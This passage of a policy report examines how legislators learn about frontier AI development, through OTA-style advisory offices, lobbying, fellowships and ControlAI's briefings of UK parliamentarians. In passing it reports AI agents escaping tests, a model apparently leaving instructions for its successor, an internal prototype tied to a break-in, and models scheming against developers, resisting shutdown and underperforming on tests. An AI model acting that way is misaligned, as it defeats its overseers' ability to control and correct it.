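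Five Democratic senators had already written to the administration on 3 August about its policy on limiting access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. One of them was Adam Schiff, whose MONITOR Act would make government approval compulsory. He and his colleagues were working on a law about pre-release testing but could not read the rules for the tests the government already ran.

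There seems to be no public report that Schumer's briefing took place or that his demand had any result. A classified meeting can go unreported, but the one in July 2023 was in the news within a day, so the lack of reports suggests that this one had not happened by early December. The framework was still secret on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking how far the industry had influenced it.

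At a briefing, officials could have explained what the government tests, but they may know less about what a developer does in the months before it submits a model. Senators could not have repeated classified details in a debate or asked an outside expert to check them.

As an alternative, Sen. Bernie Sanders arranged a private session for 16 September with speakers from outside the companies. He invited Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in (Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). The whole session was scheduled to last an hour. Sanders had proposed a pause in AI development, and Tegmark's institute had called for one in 2023, so this panel was slanted too. Cotra's presence was still valuable because she had seen OpenAI's internal records without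 working for the company.

### Lobbying and expertise

Companies also pay lobbyists to talk to legislators all year. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying and Google $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, according to Transformer. The two younger companies are catching up. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent a record $1.6 million and OpenAI a record $1 million in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million, compared with Nvidia's $1.25 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic and OpenAI would together spend about $12.7 million in a year, more than the $10 million that Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026.

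Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026). Many of them work on taxes, privacy or competition as well as AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That figure covers only AI-related work but includes clients of every kind.

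These totals do not measure what legislators learned. Federal disclosures list the issues a company lobbied on and the chambers or agencies it contacted, but not what its lobbyists said. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's second-quarter topics included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. A meeting about safety standards might have included a careful explanation of how Anthropic runs its evaluations, or only a request to change a clause.

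Critics complain that the companies dominate the supply of information to Congress. Transformer argues that company briefings fill a gap in technical knowledge on Capitol Hill and inevitably carry messages that suit the companies. The usual reply is that many of the people who understand AI already work for these companies, which pay more than Congress could. A committee that refused to hear from them would know less about training and testing.

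The reply is right about facts that only a developer has, such as how often its agents have escaped from a test, but much less convincing about what the law should do with those facts. Samuel Hammond similarly says that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts but that its views on chip exports are "obviously prejudiced by their revenue strategy". Independent advisers can help legislators separate a company's facts from its interests.

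Legislators can also learn from people who have left the companies. William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Helen Toner, a former member of its board, testified at "Insiders' Perspectives", the last of the hearings Leach studied. Former insiders can describe how decisions were made while they were there, but they may have grievances, and their knowledge quickly goes out of date.

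Legislators will have to keep asking the companies for current facts, and they can choose questions whose answers others can check. For example, OpenAI's reply on whether a model left instructions for its successor could be compared with the agents' logs that METR and Redwood Research examined. If the new majority asks that question at a public hearing in 2027, it will also have a record to consult when the company changes its procedures.

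## Advisers and trained staff inside legislatures

When a developer answers a committee's question about testing, someone has to judge whether the answer is complete. The US Congress once had an agency for this kind of work, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress stopped funding it in 1995, and in October 2026 five House members introduced a bill to bring it back. Legislators who want independent technical advice now get most of it from their legislature's research offices, from temporary expert groups, and from specialists who join a member's staff for a year or two.

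### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by law in 1972 and first funded it for fiscal 1974. Its supporters worried more about the executive branch than about companies. Rep. Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

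A study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could also ask on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The OTA's board could also start a study, and so could its director after consulting the board. Six senators and six representatives sat on the board, with equal numbers from each party. An ordinary member who wanted a study had to persuade one of these people.

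OTA's staff then collected the existing evidence, consulted outside experts and interest groups, and had reviewers check the draft. The finished report described the advantages and drawbacks of several options but did not recommend one. The committee that requested it received the full text, and all members could get a summary.

OTA produced about 750 publications. People often call these 750 reports, but the total includes background papers, memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings. At the end it had around 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, according to a fact sheet from the Foundation for American Innovation. (The Congressional Research Service gives $21.3 million because it subtracts a late cut of $0.7 million.)

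The New Republic's *It’s Time to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad* describes a 1980 study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), from when Congress was considering whether to make manufacturers put chemical markers in explosives so that police could trace bombs. The manufacturers said the markers were costly and would not work. OTA found that the markers could help the police but raised real doubts about their safety and cost. Congress eventually sided with the manufacturers, but it was able to check their claims against OTA's findings.

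In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use lie detectors more widely to investigate leaks. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded that the machines could register stress but could not reliably tell whether lying had caused it. Congress temporarily blocked the plan. Legislators now face a similar question about AI evaluations, since a model's good behaviour in a test may have more than one cause.

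The law also required executive agencies to give OTA the information it asked for. OTA's board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, which needed support from both parties because each held six votes. But the law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so it could not have evaluated a model itself. Congress never repealed this law, so it could reopen the office just by funding it.

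### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an easy first cut. Rep. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, conceded that OTA had "good, solid professionals" but argued that other agencies did much the same work. Rep. Amo Houghton, a Republican who valued the office, proposed moving a smaller version with a $15 million budget into the Congressional Research Service, but that also failed.

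Supporters and opponents of OTA both complained that it was slow. Its main reports could take 18 months or more, and some appeared after Congress had already decided. The complaint applies mostly to these long studies, because OTA answered urgent questions with briefings, memoranda and testimony. Such delays would be a serious problem for studies of AI. An 18-month study of OpenAI's procedures published in December 2026 would have begun in June 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in led the company to change many of those procedures.

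The dispute over OTA's neutrality was mostly about President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, which OTA doubted would work as claimed. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote that OTA's quality controls seemed as careful as those of its sister agencies, but accused one OTA division of setting out to discredit the plan. Sen. Jesse Helms later called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former member of Congress, said OTA had simply reported that the technology would not work.

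OTA was suspected of bias even though its board was equally divided between the parties. Democrats controlled the House until OTA's last year, so Republicans had little reason to think of the office as theirs. Even so, a 1993 study by the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. The accusations probably reflected a few conspicuous reports that its opponents remembered more than its usual work. R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* still lists OTA's political baggage among conservatives' doubts about reviving it.

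Some critics also doubted that any such analysis can be neutral, because somebody has to decide which effects of a technology to study. An adviser on AI would face the same choice. A study of AI's effect on jobs could lead Congress towards different laws than a study of its use in biological weapons, even if both were accurate.

### Advisory offices today

Two American bodies took over parts of OTA's work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers questions from members and their staff on any subject. In Europe, the British Parliament has the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), and the German Bundestag has its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB). In the European Parliament, a panel of members known as STOA oversees studies of new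 technologies.

| Body | Who chooses its work | People | Speed | Example of its AI work | What the example covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's science team | Mostly Congress, by request or by law | Projected 175 in 2025 | Short consultations on request; major reports can take a year or more | Report on generative AI (2024) | Training data, benchmarks, red-teaming, monitoring |
| CRS | Any member or committee | 543 in 2019, for all subjects | The requester's deadline | Overview of AI for Congress (2023) | Basics of generative AI, but mostly policy |
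| POST | A board of MPs, peers and outside scientists | A small team and visiting doctoral students | Usually months for a briefing | *Artificial intelligence: An explainer* (2023) | How machine learning and generative AI work |
| TAB | A Bundestag committee | A small team from a research institute in Karlsruhe | Months for a short paper, often years for a full study | Paper on ChatGPT (2023) | How language models work and learn |
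| STOA | A panel of members | A small secretariat, with outside researchers for many studies | Months to over a year | *Artificial intelligence: How does it work, why does it matter, and what can we do about it?* (2020) | Machine learning in general, before ChatGPT |

All five examples date from 2024 or earlier. Legislators can still learn from them that developers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line, but the examples are too old to cover how developers now contain agents during training or what staff do with a model for months before its release. TAB was quick, and Transformer credits Germany with one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, about six months after ChatGPT appeared, but a paper written that early also goes out of date sooner.

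GAO's October 2024 report *Artificial Intelligence* explains the most about development practices. GAO interviewed developers and read their documents to find out how they train, test and release generative AI. The report explains that test questions can leak into training data and that red-teaming may miss weaknesses, so a legislator who read it would understand why passing a test does not prove that a model is safe. It also explains that a bad test result may lead a company to delay a release.

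GAO did not check whether any of these practices work. The companies would not give it detailed information about their training data, so it could not judge whether they followed their own policies for choosing that data. The report does not discuss how developers' staff use models before release or what happens when a developer publishes a model's weights. One of its examples, a chatbot that learned offensive language from people on social media, could strengthen the mistaken belief that today's chatbots learn from every conversation. The tests it lists include a set of grade-school mathematics problems that frontier models have long been able to solve.

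GAO's team has many other subjects to cover. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 technology assessments finished or under way since 2019. Eight have "artificial intelligence" in the title. Three of those concern generative AI, and two of the three deal with how companies develop it. In one, GAO told Congress that training a large model could take tens of thousands of processors running for months and cost several hundred million dollars. A more recent GAO report on AI compares the US with other countries.

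The team has grown from 49 people in 2019. GAO expected it to have 175 in 2025, including 41 with PhDs in fields such as microbiology and materials chemistry. But GAO as a whole is shrinking, and its budget request for fiscal 2027 would support about 10% fewer staff than it had at the end of fiscal 2024.

CRS works much faster because it lets the person asking set the deadline. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration in June 2026 that if an office wants a fully referenced memo sooner than CRS can produce one, CRS may ask what the member most urgently needs to know and answer that. She also promised confidentiality: "No one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS." A member who does not know what pre-training is can therefore ask without embarrassment, which is harder at a public hearing.

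CRS has tried to use AI to catch up on its backlog of bill summaries. It tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and less than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). That figure combines results from old and new models, so it may understate what the latest ones can do. Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year for five specialists and a model that could handle confidential material.

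British legislators can also use their parliamentary libraries. The House of Lords Library prepared a 15-minute briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026 about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. It clearly explained deception and deliberate underperformance in tests, and covered the work of the government's testing institute. According to the briefing, experts agreed that AI systems could not yet undermine human control. Peers would have needed a newer briefing after the Hugging Face break-in that summer.

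### California's expert group

A legislature or governor can also convene experts to advise on a single question. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked a group of academics to advise him on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, which published a draft in March 2025 and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June. Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

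The report took about nine months, half as long as a slow OTA study, and came out while legislators were still writing the bill. It drew lessons from tobacco, fossil fuels and the early internet, where companies sometimes knew about dangers long before the public did. It focused on what developers should disclose and covered less about how a training run works.

| What the report recommended | What SB 53 did with it |
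|---|---|
| Developers should disclose more about their data, safety, security and testing | Adopted for safety and testing, but not for training data |
| Outsiders should assess risks, with legal protection for researchers acting in good faith | Mostly left out; large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Whistleblower protection should be broad, possibly covering contractors and dangerous conduct that is legal | Partly adopted, for a narrow group of employees |
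| Developers should report harmful incidents to the government | Adopted, with a narrow definition of an incident |
| Thresholds should combine several measures and be easy to update | Partly adopted; the law uses computation and revenue, and a state department recommends changes every year |

(A separate California law already required developers to describe their training data.)

The overlap is large, and the law's introduction cites the group's work, but the report did not cause everything in the right-hand column. Sen. Scott Wiener had put whistleblower protection into the bill in February 2025, before the group published its draft. He added the rules on disclosure and incidents in July, a few weeks after the final report, but he evidently did not need the report to think of them, because SB 1047, which he had also written, contained safety plans and incident reporting a year earlier.

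The report may have mattered more for Newsom, who had rejected Wiener's first bill and could now sign one that followed the advice of his own experts. That political effect would not show that anyone in Sacramento had learned how developers work. The group also had ties to the industry, since Li was running an AI start-up at the time.

### Fellows and short courses

Fellowships put specialists into legislators' offices. TechCongress places technologists with members and committees, and Horizon places people with expertise in emerging technologies in Congress and federal agencies. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a similar programme for scientists since the 1970s. The Foundation for American Innovation instead trains people who already work in Congress or the administration. It also takes more senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

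In 2023, AAAS hurriedly recruited six AI specialists, including Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) recalls interviewing on 15 August, receiving an offer three days later and flying to Washington on 30 August. She then advised Sen. Mark Kelly of Arizona for a year, analysing AI bills, meeting companies, agencies and constituents, and training his staff to use AI.

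Wagstaff also helped write a bill for a national campaign to teach consumers what AI can and cannot do. Kelly and a Republican colleague introduced it in July 2024, and it returned in 2025 as part of another bill. Without a fellow, a busy office might never have developed the idea. But consumer education is only loosely related to frontier development. Wagstaff had used machine learning for space exploration, and a fellow with that background would still have to learn how OpenAI decides that a model is ready for release.

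Demand exceeds supply. Wagstaff reports that AAAS had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings, so roughly three in five went unfilled.

Critics object to how these fellowships are funded. *Politico* reported in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies had helped fund the AAAS group Wagstaff belonged to. It also reported that Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation with links to OpenAI and Anthropic and a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. A fellow paid by a company might be less critical of it, and one paid by a foundation focused on catastrophic risks might steer an office towards those risks and away from other issues, such as discrimination in hiring.

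The programmes replied that funders do not choose the fellows or direct their work, and that fellows serve the offices that host them. This addresses the charge that funders can give fellows orders, but it is less reassuring about who applies and what they already believe, since a programme can unintentionally select people with similar views. A legislator can reduce the risk by asking who pays a fellow and what the fellow plans to do next, much as she would with a lobbyist.

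Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the fellowships do good, particularly when skilled people stay in government afterwards. But he asks why Congress relies on outside money for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". A committee also loses most of what a fellow has learned when she leaves after 12 months, whereas a permanent adviser would remember what a developer told the committee two years earlier.

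Courses are cheaper and reach more people. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI holds an annual boot camp for congressional staff that lasts about three days. That is long enough to cover the seven facts about development but too short to teach an aide to spot what is missing from a system card.

### Beyer's degree

Rep. Don Beyer went much further than a boot camp, taking machine learning classes at George Mason University at 73 while serving in Congress. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by TRT World, that he had learned about the field's development and about problems such as bias and unreliable data. He also said that learning to write code had changed how he thought about drafting a law or organising an office.

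None of this is specifically about frontier developers. But Beyer later co-wrote the draft SAFE AI Act, so he had learned about internal deployment somewhere, possibly in class, from the news or from his own advisers. He had also been interested in computers all his life, so his enthusiasm does not show that a degree would do the same for a reluctant colleague.

Few members will follow him in studying for a master's degree. An hour at the congressional AI caucus is a more realistic commitment. Rep. Anna Eshoo, who chaired the caucus with a Republican colleague, described it as a "safe place" for members to ask questions.

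### What the numbers measure

Most published evidence about these advisers consists of counts of their activities. GAO's science team provided over 90 technical consultations in 2024 and had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers by March 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). In an article for The Hill, a GAO official wrote that the agency's training sessions on AI oversight had "informed more than 500 congressional staff", but that figure would include staff who attended without paying attention.

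Surveys of users are somewhat better. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half of respondents called OTA very useful and none called it not useful. This is decent evidence that staff valued OTA, although people who never opened its reports may have been less likely to reply. It does not show what staff learned, because an aide can find a report very useful for supporting what her boss already wanted to do.

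Nobody seems to have tested legislators or their staff before and after they used one of these offices, hosted a fellow or took a course. Because some AAAS openings went unfilled, researchers could give the same short quiz to offices that found a fellow and offices that wanted one but did not find one. The two groups would have similar interest in science, so that would not explain a difference in their scores. But fellows choose among offices and may prefer the best-informed ones, so the offices with fellows might have scored higher anyway.

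*The New Republic* argues that lawmakers already receive too much advice, and that their problem is less a lack of knowledge than a lack of capacity to sort that advice and work out which claims are true. This is a good argument for permanent advisers and a fair reason not to judge legislators by quiz scores alone, but members still need to know a few facts. A member who assumes that nobody uses a model before its release, for example, will not ask her advisers about its use by the developer's staff.

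### The proposals to rebuild the office

Reps. Mark Takano, Sean Casten, Bill Foster, Don Beyer and Jay Obernolte, the only Republican among them, introduced a bill on 29 October 2026 that would reopen OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes the bill's details, several of which address complaints about OTA.

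Any member or committee could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to reply within 14 days. The board would still approve major assessments, but it would have to balance requests from the two parties as far as practical. Each year the office would publish how many requests from each party it had completed. It could take on scientists and engineers from universities or companies for up to a year, with safeguards against conflicts of interest.

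Fourteen days would be enough to catch many drafting mistakes, such as a compute threshold defined as a speed, but not to discover what a developer had left out of its safety report, unless the company cooperated. The board's subpoena power might be the most valuable thing the new office inherited for finding such omissions. The office would also have to rely on government testers or outside assessors for evaluations, unless the sponsors change the old ban on test facilities.

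The bill's weak point is that it specifies no funding. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* gives the latest request as $6 million a year. The House approved that amount in 2019, but the final law did not include it. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for it again, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025).

GAO's budget request for fiscal 2027 is about $284,000 per employee, including overheads ($910 million / 3,210). At that rate, $6 million would pay for 21 people. If each of the 535 voting members of Congress sent one request a year, each employee would have to answer about 25, or one every two weeks, which would leave no time for a major assessment. Not every member would send requests, but some committees would send them often. OTA's last budget would be worth about $45 million today, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American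 Innovation thinks an equivalent office would now need closer to $100 million.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, has drafted two alternatives and was looking for sponsors in July 2026. Its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would give GAO's science team a legal basis for ten years and $13.4 million a year. This would avoid creating a new agency and protect the team from being quietly closed in a bad budget year. But at GAO's average cost per person, a team of 175 people costs about $50 million, so most of the team's money would still have to come from GAO's general budget.

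The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's other draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create a science and technology adviser for Congress, chosen from the staff of GAO or CRS. The adviser would help committees recruit specialists, lend them staff and keep a database of fellows. The adviser's office would also hold monthly briefings "with contributions from leaders in technology industries". Companies would therefore have a regular part in briefings from an office meant to give independent advice, although an expert host could at least challenge them. Either chamber could dismiss the adviser by a simple resolution, which needs only a majority in that chamber. OTA's director was better protected, because removing him required a vote of a board on which the parties had equal numbers.

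Of the three proposals, the revived office would fit the problem best if Congress funded it adequately, because it would provide both quick answers and longer studies under a board that both parties control. With a budget of $6 million, strengthening GAO's team would probably achieve more, since the team already exists and has published on how companies develop AI.

The House bill's sponsors introduced it with only about two months left to pass it, so they will almost certainly have to start again in January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Those majorities improve the odds of funding, but they also make Obernolte's support more important, because the next time Republicans were in charge, they could easily cut an office that only Democrats had wanted.

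## Direct briefings by campaigners and trials of informing legislators

Campaign groups approach legislators directly, while parliamentary research offices mostly wait for members' requests. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence (AI so capable that people could no longer control it), has briefed more than 100 British legislators since 2024 and published unusually detailed accounts of the briefings. The people who gave the briefings wrote these accounts, which record the number of signatures gathered but not whether legislators could answer questions correctly.

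### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. Its staff emailed parliamentarians, including many who had shown no interest in AI, and kept following up until they got a reply. Those who agreed to meet got a briefing of about 45 minutes, usually from two staff members, and a request to sign a statement. ControlAI hoped they would then speak publicly and eventually propose legislation.

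The figures come from *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, who leads the work. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone. About 42% of the sample were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. Over 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026.

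Her earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes the briefing. The briefing relies on a 2023 statement by Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The briefer shows the parliamentarian their names before explaining what worries them. A main point is that AI is "grown, not built", meaning trained rather than programmed. The briefer may add an experiment in which models schemed against their developers, a comparison with the safety rules for bridges and medicines, and a poll in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

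In its own short statement, the campaign repeats what the scientists and company heads said about extinction, praises specialised AI, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

Some signatories then raised the subject in Parliament. On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax opened a House of Lords debate on the risks of superintelligence and said there might be only about five years to act (Hansard, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). MPs also wrote articles and asked ministers about a ban.

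### What the briefers say lawmakers did not know

García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, and had mostly used a chatbot now and then for simple tasks. Their staff knew slightly more. One aide told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

Two of her examples are about development practices. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to do so. This follows from the first of the seven facts, and their surprise fits the American survey in which a third of adults thought programmers had written rules for chatbots. Another parliamentarian assured her that if a company's system posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it. This parliamentarian evidently knew that the company decides whether to release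 a system, but had a lot of confidence that it would decide well.

García Martínez also quotes a campaigner in Washington who writes as Mass_Driver. According to the campaigner, at least five congressional offices were surprised in December 2024 to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In early 2025, a member of the House did not know that people cannot simply read a language model's workings, and the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is.

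These anecdotes are better evidence in one respect than the surveys in which officials rated their own knowledge, because a 45-minute conversation can expose mistakes that a questionnaire does not cover. But nobody tested the parliamentarians, and García Martínez does not count how many were surprised. The sample also mixes people curious enough to accept a cold invitation with people who may have accepted because they knew little. And campaigners have a reason to remember ignorance, since it shows that their work is needed.

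The lesson that AI is grown could also lead legislators to greatly underestimate developers' influence over their models. Developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, but a parliamentarian who remembered only the slogan might conclude that a company could do nothing about a deceptive model except switch it off.

### Sobel's amendment and bill

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. ControlAI helped draft the amendment. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists 11 other sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

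The amendment would have let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. Ministers would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and a company could have gone to the High Court.

Under the amendment, an emergency counts only if an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre helps to cause it, and those words are defined as available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A model that only its developer's staff can use, like the internal prototype in the Hugging Face break-in, would probably fall outside this definition. If such a model had brought down a hospital network from a British data centre, the minister might have had no power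 to act. The drafters did consider development, since the duties on operators extend to data centres used for training, but they seem to have missed that a model can cause an emergency before its release.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that the amendment could have been the first text to define superintelligence in law. This overstates what the amendment does, because the quoted words come from a list of subjects for a six-monthly government report and describe a wider group of dangerous systems, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'".

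MPs debated the amendment on 16 June. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists it with more than 20 other proposed changes. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, MPs voted on only three, so they did not decide on most of the changes individually.

Sobel went much further on 8 September, when he introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The law firm notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, for lack of time and government support. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill (Stan (2026), in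 *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government declined but was exploring narrower measures, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that may differ from the version Sobel introduced, reflects a better understanding of when risk begins than the amendment does. It defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Since nobody can test for that until such a system exists, the draft also restricts four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the model can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers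 would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding these skills during training.

Under the draft, a company that deliberately made a model much better at hacking on its own would commit an offence, even if it wanted to use the model to find and fix flaws, because intended benefits are no defence. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could pay the greater of £18 million and 10% of its worldwide turnover. The draft would also ban AI research carried out largely by AI, unless a person approved the goals and methods before each important stage.

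It is unclear how many of the 70 signatories knew this. The clauses are good evidence of ControlAI's understanding of training, but not of its supporters'. A researcher could learn more by asking the supporters whether the bill would allow a company to train a model for cyber-defence.

### What a signature shows

García Martínez treats a legislator's public stance as a "tangible, verifiable signal that they understand the issue" and care about it. This view has some merit, because parliamentarians are polite in meetings and their praise there means little, while signing a public statement carries some risk of looking foolish. Aides and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". She also expects supporters to be able to defend their decision in their own words if a journalist asks, so campaigners need to do more than charm them.

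But a parliamentarian can sign in good faith without knowing anything about development practices. The statement's first sentence accurately reports what other people have said, and the rest does not mention training, testing, staff use or release. The briefing also deliberately relies on famous names, because García Martínez thinks she lacks the authority to make the case for extinction risk by herself. It is sensible for a busy politician to rely on experts, but one who does so may not understand the argument.

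Supporters' speeches are not much better evidence of understanding, because the briefers deliberately supply points that are easy to repeat. Briefers teach that developers are building agents as well as tools, and when Sobel introduced his bill, he told MPs that superintelligent AI "would not be a tool that we can leverage". He may understand the point well, but his sentence is too close to the briefing for a listener to tell.

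Colleagues' example also influences whether MPs sign. García Martínez reports that the first signatures were the hardest to get, and that the number of supporters then grew steadily from about 10 to 40 or 50. After that it grew faster, as supporters introduced their colleagues and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. The hundredth signatory therefore took a much smaller risk than the first, and their signature is weaker evidence of careful thought.

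An assessment of the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in doing good cost-effectively, contains figures that weaken the inference further. lgonza and a co-author count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, from more than 160 meetings. They put the conversion rate at about 48.5%, leaving out people who signed by email or before their meeting had started. If each of 160 meetings had been with one politician who had not yet signed, the briefings would have produced

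0.485 × 160 ≈ 78 signatures.

The other 47 or so signatures, more than a third of the total, would have come from people who signed without being briefed first. The true number depends on how many politicians attended each meeting and how many meetings were follow-ups. Some of these people may already have known a great deal, but their signatures are not evidence of what legislators learn from briefings.

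The conversion rate had risen from about one in three a year earlier. Better explanations may be the reason, but a larger share of the later meetings also came through introductions, and people are probably more sympathetic to someone a friend introduced than to someone who sent a cold email.

Supporters also want different things. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who speaks for the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean both recognising superintelligence as a threat and investing seriously in Britain's own AI. A ban on superintelligence is compatible with a bigger British AI industry, but someone who cares mostly about the industry could sign for reasons that have little to do with loss of control.

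ControlAI also teaches one side of a dispute. Its staff tell parliamentarians that nobody can develop superintelligence safely or controllably, and they go on to discuss a ban with those who have signed a statement in favour of binding rules. Many researchers share the worry, but others think that the danger is remote or that better training and monitoring can deal with it, and some who take it seriously would prefer licensing to a ban. A good briefing on development practices would be useful to legislators whatever their view. García Martínez advises briefers to be honest about how certain they are, and several parliamentarians told her that companies already lobby them about AI's benefits, so her briefings may leave them with a more balanced picture than before.

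### How fast the campaign recruited

The Forum assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest and cheapest. It concludes that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Its authors disclose as a conflict of interest that they belong to a group some of ControlAI's staff founded and that ControlAI commented on their draft.

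The comparison looks less favourable for MPs alone. Of ControlAI's 125 supporters, 32 are members of devolved legislatures and the other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 47 are MPs.

| Campaign | Aim | MPs | Period | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for powerful AI | About 47 | 16 months | 35 | About 3 |
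| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour, but with more staff, and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. Its rate falls to 28 MPs a year if counted from September 2024, when García Martínez says the briefings began, rather than from December. The authors reply that the other causes were already familiar. Parliament had declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began, whereas only one sitting legislator anywhere, Ted Lieu in the US, had signed a statement on extinction from AI when ControlAI started. That is a fair point, and the Big Ask's 412 MPs also made a smaller commitment, which was to sign a parliamentary motion.

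None of this measures legislators' understanding, because a campaign with an equally good list of names and a false explanation of how models work might have done just as well.

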